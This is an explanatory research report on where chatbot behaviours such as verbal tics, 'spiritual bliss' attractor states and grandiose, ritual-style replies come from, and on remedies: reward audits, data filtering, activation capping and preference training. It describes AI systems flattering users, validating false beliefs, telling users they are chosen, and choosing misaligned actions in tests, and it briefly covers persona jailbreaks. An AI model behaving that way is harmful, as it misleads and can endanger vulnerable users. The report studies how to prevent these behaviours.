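The audit explained why the model mentioned goblins when it had the Nerdy instructions, but not why it did so without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had those instructions, yet over the course of training, mentions without them rose by nearly the same proportion. Developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can reinforce a habit each time the model is trained on them. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons,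 trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option, which supports the claim that the habit had spread. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit. The trace is convincing, but OpenAI hasn't reported the goblin rate of a model trained from the start without the reward, which would measure the reward's effect directly.

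Usage statistics narrowed the search to one personality, and the audit then had to compare only a limited number of reward signals instead of billions of documents. The one text search that OpenAI describes was for known words in a known set of post-training examples. None of this required document attribution. An influence function applied to the pretraining data might well have pointed to fantasy novels, which could explain how the model learned the word but not why the model used it in advice about software.

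OpenAI could investigate ritual-style replies in the same way. It could count them by model version, personality and whether ChatGPT's memory was on, then check whether its rewards were higher for them than for plain replies to the same prompts. A judge's score for grandiose escalation could replace the word count.

A reward audit can't fully explain the behaviour, because reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already produces at least occasionally. The audit doesn't show why goblins, rather than wizards or robots, were already a common choice for a playful metaphor. Pretraining text is a likely source of that preference, though OpenAI didn't look for a source there.

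### Zen conversations late in OLMo's training

With an open model, researchers can look for when a behaviour appears in training. In an informal experiment in 2026, a researcher had two copies of OLMo talk to each other for 30 turns after an open-ended prompt such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want," then repeated this with versions saved at different points in post-training. The researcher was looking for attractor states, the themes or styles that a model's long conversations tend to settle into.

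During supervised fine-tuning, the conversations got stuck on polite assistant phrases. At step 6,000, all five ended with the copies repeating the same text to each other. Preference training brought more variety, including coding tutorials and a fantasy story. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics, gene editing and the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had become what the researcher called "pure zen", with lines such as "I listen. I wait. I am."

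Pretraining ended before any of these versions were made, so it can't explain the change between them. That fits the idea that post-training pulls conversations toward this behaviour. But each version had only five conversations, each with a different opening prompt. Four zen conversations out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval). In the final released model, only two of the five were zen, which is compatible with 5% to 85%. The researcher concluded that OLMo has no clear attractor state.

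The experiment also followed only a few models through post-training, with no repeat runs, and the researcher described the styles informally instead of having judges score them blind. Nobody audited the rewards, so we don't know what caused the change. A conversation in which two copies of a model sit quietly together is also quite different from one in which a chatbot tells a user that they are being initiated.

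### Claude's "spiritual bliss"

Much more data exists on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 report on the model's tests, describes conversations between two copies of the model given minimal instructions. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and later wrote spiritual or poetic messages. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training.

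In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Claude drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but hardly ever mentioned supernatural beings, so the content was unlike ChatGPT's invocations of Molech. Claude's drift into the bliss state is a closer parallel to ChatGPT's behaviour. It occurred even in automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, with about 13% of those interactions reaching the bliss state within 50 turns.

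Later models behaved differently, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The bliss state appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6's conversations usually ended with an exchange of single emoji (57%), while 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why they couldn't end.

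Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) got a different result for one of these models in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models and had an AI judge assign each stretch of text to one of six phases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the two spiritual phases within the first half of its conversations, as did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly stayed in earlier phases.

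The disagreement about Sonnet 4.5 may be due to different definitions. Anthropic counted endings with long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas the judge's categories included any convergence on spiritual or meditative language. The opening prompts also differed. Anthropic's figures are therefore good evidence that the most extreme form disappeared, but weaker evidence that newer models have lost the underlying tendency.

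### Competing explanations of the bliss state

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the state as a slight bias that recursion amplifies. The blog post compares it to asking ChatGPT to reproduce an image hundreds of times, where a bias too small to notice in one copy eventually takes over the picture. A simple formula shows when this can happen. Let x be how spiritual a message is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that

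next x = a·x + b

where a is the share that carries over from the previous message and b is a small push that the model adds each time. The level eventually settles at b ÷ (1 − a). With a push of 0.05, it settles at 0.1 if half carries over, but at 1 if 95% does. (These numbers are invented.) A user who keeps asking practical questions would lower a, while a second copy of the same model would keep it high.

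The 95% case reaches only 0.30 after 7 messages but 0.79 after 30. This fits Anthropic's observation that when Claude Opus 4 could end the conversation at any time, it did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching the bliss state.

Amplification doesn't explain why the conversations change character as they go on. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish broadly accept the idea, but the interviewer, Clara Collier, objects that amplification should make the conversations more and more manic. Instead they pass from philosophy to mania and then to near silence. Fish agrees that simple extrapolation wouldn't predict these phases. He is also surprised that spirituality, out of all of Claude's tendencies, is the one that comes to dominate.

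Character training could explain the theme. The blog post suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the most natural character with those traits is "kind of a hippie". Bowman similarly suspects that models learn during fine-tuning to take conversations in a warm, curious direction. Under this explanation, both stages of training contribute, because post-training selects the warm character but the association between warmth and talk of cosmic unity presumably comes from the pretraining text.

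The state could also result from the model's tendency to agree. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* proposes that two models may move towards statements that neither can contradict, and "everything is one" is hard to dispute. It also suggests that each message might be simpler, more confident or more focused on the conversation itself than the last. A chatbot that avoids contradicting its user could drift in the same way towards agreeing that the user has been chosen, since nobody can disprove it.

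However, agreement doesn't explain why different models settle on different subjects. In the informal experiment that included OLMo, GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures instead of becoming spiritual. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each response into an embedding and found that every model's conversations ended in a characteristic region of the embedding space. The regions were similar when Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three random seeds, and different models' conversations still ended in different regions when the models had no side to defend.

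Their separation score is less convincing than these repeats. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the model's own spread. That average already includes the spread, so the score is above 1 whenever the other model's endpoints vary at all. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and half of the eight models compared scored lower.

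The forum post also discusses whether models prefer the bliss state or fall into it when they reach the limits of their abilities. A commenter took Claude's positive descriptions of the transcripts as evidence of a preference. The reply was that a model can call a state joyous without steering towards it. Claude's tendency to leave early is also evidence against a strong preference.

On balance, amplification of a trained character seems the best explanation, with agreement helping to keep a conversation going in the same direction once it has started. But Bowman points out that the Claude models differ in both pretraining data and fine-tuning, and are "so far from being controlled experiments" that comparing them reveals little about the origin of the behaviour. The fall from 32% to zero could therefore have come from changes in either pretraining or fine-tuning.

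In one comparison, Lopez-Sola and colleagues held pretraining fixed by giving a survey of beliefs about the world to Llama 3.1 70B before and after Meta's post-training. The pretrained model scored within the human range on whether the world is alive and intentional rather than mechanical, and the post-trained model scored significantly lower. Post-training made this model's stated worldview less mystical, so any pull towards mysticism must depend on the kind of post-training. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and survey answers may not predict behaviour in a long conversation.

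### Crossing two kinds of pretraining with two kinds of post-training

Researchers would need to vary both stages in the same experiment to separate the two explanations. They could pretrain some models on all the data and others on the same data without one group of similar sources, such as occult manuals. They would then post-train two copies of each model. One copy would get plain post-training, which rewards accurate and restrained answers, and the other would get warm post-training, which rewards answers that please users and keep them talking. Adding the second kind of post-training would take little compute compared with the pretraining.

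The result of interest is whether removing the cluster has the same effect under both kinds of post-training:

interaction = (all data − cluster removed, with warm post-training) − (all data − cluster removed, with plain post-training)

The table gives invented percentages of grandiose conversations for three possible outcomes.

| Source of the behaviour | All data, plain | Cluster removed, plain | All data, warm | Cluster removed, warm | Interaction |
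|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster, whatever the post-training | 12% | 4% | 12% | 4% | 0 points |
| Warm post-training, with or without the cluster | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 0 points |
| The cluster and warm post-training together | 2% | 2% | 12% | 3% | 9 points |

We would expect the last row if post-training created the tendency toward these replies and occult manuals were the main source of their vocabulary. If self-help writing could provide substitute vocabulary, the result would look more like the middle row. The outcome could also differ between the score for mystical language and the score for casting the user as chosen.

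When the interaction is large, asking what share of the behaviour comes from pretraining no longer makes sense. In the last row, removing the cluster eliminates 9 of the 12 points (75%), and switching to plain post-training eliminates 10 (83%). These add up to 158% because most of the behaviour needs both causes, so removing either one prevents it. A developer could choose whichever change was cheaper or did less harm to the model's other abilities.

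Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose the cluster doubles the rate of grandiose conversations under both kinds of post-training, from 1% to 2% and from 6% to 12%. The increases are 1 and 6 percentage points, so the interaction is 5 points, but there is no interaction in the ratios. Researchers should report both measures. They would also need about twice as many runs of each kind to detect an interaction as to detect a simple difference of the same size.

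### What similar experiments have found

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on grandiose replies, but Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a similar design to study cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and scored the resulting models for 32 biases.

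Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 on a measure of how well they formed groups, where 1 is perfect. Grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

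This favours pretraining as the source of those biases, though even the better grouping was weak. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so data alone doesn't explain the effect. For grandiosity, the more important limitation is that the main experiment used only supervised fine-tuning on general instructions. A reward for engagement could encourage grandiose replies much more directly than either dataset encouraged a bias.

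In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mixtures of mathematical text, including sets of solutions with recognisable formats, then applied reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the format, but reinforcement learning still usually made the models converge on a single format from their pretraining data.

The format the models converged on could depend on the pretraining mixture. One model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in the format of another dataset, TinyGSM. After reinforcement learning, it wrote almost everything in the TinyGSM format. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares were similar, but the same reinforcement learning shifted the model towards the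 OpenMathInstruct1 format instead, and it ended up less accurate.

If chatbots behave similarly, rewarding them for pleasing users could amplify a ritual format that nobody meant to encourage, and the amount of occult text in pretraining could help determine whether this happens. A test before post-training might not detect this, because the two models looked much the same until reinforcement learning began. However, these were small models solving school mathematics, and the preferred format also changed with model size.

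Pretraining can still affect a model's behaviour after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave identical post-training to models pretrained on different amounts of text about AI. When a system prompt instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, the one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on the unfiltered data.

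But the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that post-training may be able to target an undesirable behaviour more easily when the model has seen more examples of it. They didn't repeat the pretraining runs, so the result could be partly chance. If the effect is real, a model that had never read a cult leader's promises of initiation might be harder to train out of making such promises.

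## Filtering the pretraining data

If removing occult manuals and retraining made a small model less grandiose, a developer could leave them out of the next full-sized model too. Developers already filter pretraining text for other reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing near-duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content, with filters for individual harms to follow. A filter for grandiosity would be harder to build because promises of initiation don't share a word that a developer could search for, as OpenAI could with "goblin" in its fine-tuning data.

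### How a filter is built

Developers often filter in two stages. They first search for suspicious documents with a keyword list, which takes little compute. A classifier, usually a small model trained on labelled examples, then scores each document found, and the developers remove those that score above a chosen threshold.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples then checked the documents that contained at least two of these terms, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining collection. The whole process took less than 1% as much computation as training the model on the filtered data.

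Recall is the share of target documents that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are targets. On a test set where roughly a third of the documents were targets, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on ordinary web text was probably much lower. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If those were the true targets, the keyword list's precision on the pretraining data was about 11% (0.94 ÷ 8.42).

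Ritual manuals may be even rarer. The table uses invented numbers for a web crawl, with a keyword list that includes "altar", "sigil" and "offering".

| Kind of text | Pages in the crawl | Removed by keywords alone | Removed with a low classifier threshold | Removed with a high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ritual manuals (the target) | 20,000 | 19,000 | 17,100 | 9,500 |
| Scripture and sermons | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 15,000 | 600 |
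| Religious history | 500,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Fantasy and horror | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 60,000 | 4,000 |
| Everything else | 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| **Recall** | | 95% | 86% | 48% |
| **Precision** | | 1.9% | 15% | 63% |

The keyword list finds nearly all the manuals, but it also removes 30% of the scripture and sermons, 40% of the religious history and 20% of the fantasy and horror. A classifier with a low threshold reduces these losses to 1.5%, 4% and 3%, but it still removes more than five other pages for every manual. With a high threshold, most of the pages removed are manuals, but over half the manuals stay in the data.

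The lost history pages would tend to be those that mention altars and offerings, which are also the most likely to explain who Molech was, as the man who contacted The Atlantic had asked. O'Brien and colleagues set a very low threshold, 0.0105, because they preferred losing harmless biology to keeping dangerous biology. That choice is sensible for weapons but harder to justify for a chatbot's tone. Any filter may also reduce a model's general ability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that, with enough computing power, not filtering at all can give the best results.

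A classifier can also do well in testing and then fail on real data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared several ways to detect information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored highest, at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when they added the Claude classifier as a second stage after the small one, filtering no longer reduced the trained model's dangerous knowledge. They suggest that this happened because their test documents were synthetic and differed from real web pages. Someone building a grandiosity classifier should therefore test it on real sermons and novels.

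### Filtering out knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, where guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model scored 43% and the most strictly filtered one 35%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the scores were 36% and 24%. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 44.9% to 43.2%, but it was 44.8% for a model that used the classifier as well as the keyword list to filter data for the last part of training.

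The filtered models were also harder to train on the missing biology. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with existing post-training safeguards.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter reduced accuracy on a similar test from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing gives 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

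1 − (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Performance on prose, code and general knowledge didn't drop significantly.

Filtering individual tokens can be more precise than filtering documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They either stopped the model from learning to predict medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. With replacement, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, reducing performance on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. In principle, a developer could use the same method to remove an invocation from a horror novel and keep the rest of the book.

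### Why a style is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, than for precise scientific facts. Such facts come from a small subset of documents, but a model can be toxic without precise knowledge. O'Brien's team tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered text.

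Grandiosity is probably harder to filter out than virology because, like rudeness, it appears in many kinds of text. The claim that the reader has been chosen appears in cult literature, but also in fantasy novels, horoscopes and sales copy. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a common view that post-training builds the assistant's persona from fragments of many speakers' personas. If so, a model could assemble a guru persona from the text that remains after filtering. Rathi and Radford point out that filtering medicine removes most of the medical tokens a model would have seen, whereas the words in a toxic post also appear in harmless text. Words such as "gate", "blood" and "chosen" also appear in harmless text.

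Users can also supply the style. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Similarly, once Shroff had told ChatGPT she wanted to make a blood offering, even a model trained without occult manuals would have had some ritual vocabulary to draw on.

Post-training could bring the grandiose style back even after the pretraining data is filtered. Suppose filtering cut the share of grandiose replies the model gives before reinforcement learning from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Of a million replies sampled during reinforcement learning, about 1,000 would still be grandiose, and a reward that favoured them could make them common again. Filtering the fine-tuning data as well might not help, since Rosser and Lee couldn't remove a habit of emotional validation that way.

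Filtering may even make unwanted behaviour harder to correct. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models pretrained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters once models are corrected for toxicity. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They trained two models on each mixture, then tried several ways to make them less toxic. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

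| Pretraining text | No correction | Instruction in the prompt | Weak steering | Strong steering | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 29.1 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was at first more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic than the clean model after every correction. Li and colleagues argue that a model with few examples of toxicity represents it in directions that overlap with other concepts, which makes toxicity hard to suppress alone, and that more examples give toxicity a clearer direction. Beyond about 10%, however, extra 4chan text made steering less effective. Strong steering also damaged general language prediction more in the 4chan model than in the clean one.

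The forum is an extreme source, and the models were small. The result is a good reason to measure a filter's effect after post-training, but a weaker reason to add more cult literature.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering didn't make this kind of control harder for medicine. After training to refuse medical questions, a model whose pretraining data had its medical tokens replaced refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it refused few other questions. They think the filtered model had learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. But filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. A chatbot has to make a similarly fine distinction to help a practising pagan plan a ceremony without offering one to somebody who only asked about a television show.

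### Removing or adding text about AI

Tice and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of filtering for a disposition. They tried removing text about AI from the pretraining data, and also tried adding synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The table shows how often the resulting models chose a misaligned action on questions based on articles and similar sources.

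| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Text about AI removed and good examples added | 4% | 16% | 7% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points before post-training but by only 4 to 10 points afterwards, depending on the system prompt. Once the good examples were in the data, filtering made little further difference. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered data contained almost nothing, good or bad, about how an AI behaves in such situations.

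The added documents closely matched the test, with about 2,800 for each article-based question. But they also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks, for which the researchers hadn't written any documents. Stories were much less effective. For one set, the researchers rewrote public-domain fiction to include a kind and reliable AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. The researchers suggest that novels spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that the model couldn't apply lessons from everyday adventures to high-stakes decisions.

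The personality results are less encouraging for reducing grandiosity. Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on a test of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Its answers were closer to random guessing, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave. Post-training removed most of the differences between models on these traits. Text about AI safety dilemmas therefore seems to have a fairly narrow effect, and a developer would need examples about flattery and mysticism to change those habits.

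Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that pretraining is the natural stage to intervene on a persona, because their concept vectors formed early and still worked after post-training. They suggest filtering the data as one method. Tice and colleagues' results also support intervening during pretraining, but they support adding new text more than filtering.

### Penalising selected tokens

Filtering can reduce a propensity substantially before post-training. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, compared several methods on small models trained on a billion tokens of web text. For each prompt, a model wrote 25 short continuations, and the researchers measured how often at least one was toxic. These are the results for a model with 1 billion parameters:

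| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 18.7 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 45% | 18.5 |
| Remove documents a toxicity classifier flags | 36% | 18.6 |
| Preference training | 43% | 19.1 |
| Penalise influential tokens (IF-GUIDE) | 7% | 22.2 |

The classifier filter had an advantage, because the researchers used the same classifier to judge the continuations. IF-GUIDE still did far better. It selects up to 2% of the training tokens by their influence and trains the model to make them less likely:

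loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

The first term is the usual training loss, and the researchers set λ to 1. After filtering, a model can still learn the same behaviour from whatever toxic text remains, whereas the penalty trains the model against it.

For subtler toxicity, such as stereotypes, IF-GUIDE cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 56% to 23%, while the classifier filter cut it to 41%. These figures are probably a better guide to grandiosity, which rarely depends on an obviously bad word. The penalty made the 1-billion-parameter model worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers instead applied it in further training after pretraining, toxicity fell by a similar factor and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

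Penalising the tokens in "you have been chosen" could have side effects, because the phrase also appears in job offers and jury summonses. The experiments measured continuations of at most 20 tokens, so they can't show whether a penalty would prevent a slow escalation over many messages.

### Weights, labels and sober text

Removal and penalties are two settings of a more general method. Let S be the selected text and w its weight in training:

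loss = loss on everything else + w × loss on S

Ordinary training has w = 1, removal has w = 0, and IF-GUIDE's penalty has w = −1. A developer who was unsure about a cluster could choose an intermediate value, such as 0.5. Mistakes would then do less harm, because a misclassified history page would still contribute to training.

Another option is to add sober text that contains the same cue word. The invented numbers from the earlier example with reference text, fiction and occult practice allow a rough comparison.

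| Change to the training data | Probability of a ritual-style reply |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Halve the weight of occult practice | 17% |
| Triple the cue word's frequency in reference text | 14% |
| Remove occult practice completely | 10% |
| Remove occult practice and triple the cue word's frequency in reference text | 6% |

Even removing all the occult practice text only halves the probability, because much of its weight shifts to fiction. Adding reference text achieves more than half of that reduction without deleting anything, but it would have to cover each cue word. A thousand good pages about Molech would not help with prompts about another obscure god. The example also leaves out post-training, which could change all of these figures.

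The added text has to be accurate and well designed. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to reduce their knowledge further, but the training often improved their scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Labelling keeps all the text in the training data and marks what kind it is. A developer could put "This is a work of fiction" before every novel and SCP entry, then have the chatbot write its answers after a label for factual text. Chen and colleagues note that a model trained this way still learns the labelled material, so a user might bring it out with a clever prompt. This objection is serious for information about weapons but minor here, because a chatbot should be able to write an invocation for a novelist who asks for one.

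Li and colleagues tested two labelling methods. Marking each training text as toxic or non-toxic, then prompting with the non-toxic label, lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on one test but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on the other. Writing a numerical toxicity score beside each text lowered toxicity to 22.0 and 28.3 on the same tests. So labels can work well with some prompts and hardly at all with others. A fiction label might likewise have little effect when a conversation already reads like a story.

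A developer may not need to restart pretraining to try adding text. Tice and colleagues trained a finished pretrained model on another billion tokens, half of them good examples. After post-training, with no system prompt, it chose misaligned actions 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that had seen such examples throughout pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), however, found that starting early, either at the beginning or a fifth of the way through, had benefits in ordinary use. For grandiosity, trying the late addition first would make sense because it requires only about 0.2% as many tokens as Tice and colleagues' full pretraining run.

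## Training and steering against the behaviour

A developer can also change a chatbot's instructions, activations or post-training without changing the pretraining data. The quickest of these changes take hours, while filtering the pretraining data has no effect until the developer pretrains another model.

### Instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. Changing it doesn't alter the model's parameters. When its April 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI first tried changing the prompt. Willison (2025) compares the old prompt, which included "Try to match the user's vibe", with the new one, which told the model to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the old wording wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

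OpenAI gave no figures for how much the new prompt helped. In controlled tests, instructions have sometimes done very little. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B to praise users and agree with their answers to arithmetic problems, then tried seven warnings that the user might be wrong. Even the best warning only slightly reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers. An instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless also made almost no difference to Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model.

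Instructions in the system prompt can also become less effective during a conversation. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed a system-prompt persona much less closely after a few turns, as the attention mechanism gave the prompt less weight. This makes it harder to use such instructions to prevent a behaviour that builds up over several messages.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis measures how closely a model's activations resemble those of its default assistant. Activation capping stops them from moving too far away. If h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the lowest position allowed, the rule is

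h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 10. An activation at position 12 doesn't change, because the minimum is 0. At position 4 the minimum is −6, so the rule adds 6v and moves the activation up to 10. The rest of the activation, which carries most of the information about the subject, stays the same.

To choose τ, the researchers measured the positions of 912,000 replies that models gave as themselves or in a role. Setting τ at the 25th percentile, close to the default assistant's average, worked best. They had to cap several layers at once, 8 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

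The researchers tested the cap on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. With that reduction, a model that gave harmful replies 65% of the time would still do so about 26% of the time. They chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the cap may do somewhat worse on new prompts.

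The evidence on delusional conversations consists of a few replays, including the one in which Qwen had called the user a pioneer. In another, Llama without the cap endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the distress. A cap probably can't remove grandiosity that the default assistant already has. For example, it might not stop ChatGPT from readily offering another ceremony, since that is fairly typical assistant behaviour.

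Another option is to steer the model towards a sceptical role. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, can reduce sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. Capping and steering don't change a model's parameters, so the model needs the intervention whenever it is used.

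### Preference training against escalation

Preference training changes the parameters. A developer could collect pairs of replies to the same conversation, one plain and one ritual-style, and train the model to favour the plain one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(plain reply) − Δ(ritual-style reply)])

Here Δ is how much training has changed the log-probability of a reply, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the change. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the ritual-style reply to the plain one. An influence function could trace the same log-probability difference, so a developer could use one set of replies for both training and tracing.

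The amount of data can be modest. *MONICA* (2025) describes preference training against sycophancy with 2,000 pairs, on three models of up to 8 billion parameters. For grandiose escalation, some pairs should come from late in a conversation, after the chatbot has produced a ritual, because pairs from the first turn alone wouldn't teach it how to recover.

With reinforcement learning, the developer could instead subtract a penalty from the usual reward:

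reward = usual reward − λ × judged grandiosity

No one seems to have published a measurement of either method's effect on grandiose escalation. The closest evidence is on toxicity, which preference training reduced by about a quarter in Coalson and colleagues' experiment.

Similar training can also cause the problem. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning from human feedback favoured agreeing with users over telling the truth, and training models to be warm made them validate more false beliefs. If the people who rank replies enjoy being told they are special, preference training will make such replies more common.

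### Removing the reward that caused it

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

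Adding a new reward with a small weight can be enough to make reinforcement learning favour flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plain reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main reward alone would favour the plain reply. If user ratings get 30% of the weight, the plain reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training would favour the flattering reply.

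OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. The model did well on standard tests and the users who tried it liked it, but no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

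The case is good evidence that a developer can quickly undo a change in tone by going back to an earlier model. It is weaker evidence about the role of the ratings reward, because OpenAI reversed the whole update at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The reversal also didn't prevent all mystical replies. The Molech conversations took place in July, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so the update can't explain them.

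OpenAI also promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. Removing a harmful reward helps only models trained afterwards, as OpenAI found when GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins.

### Preventative steering

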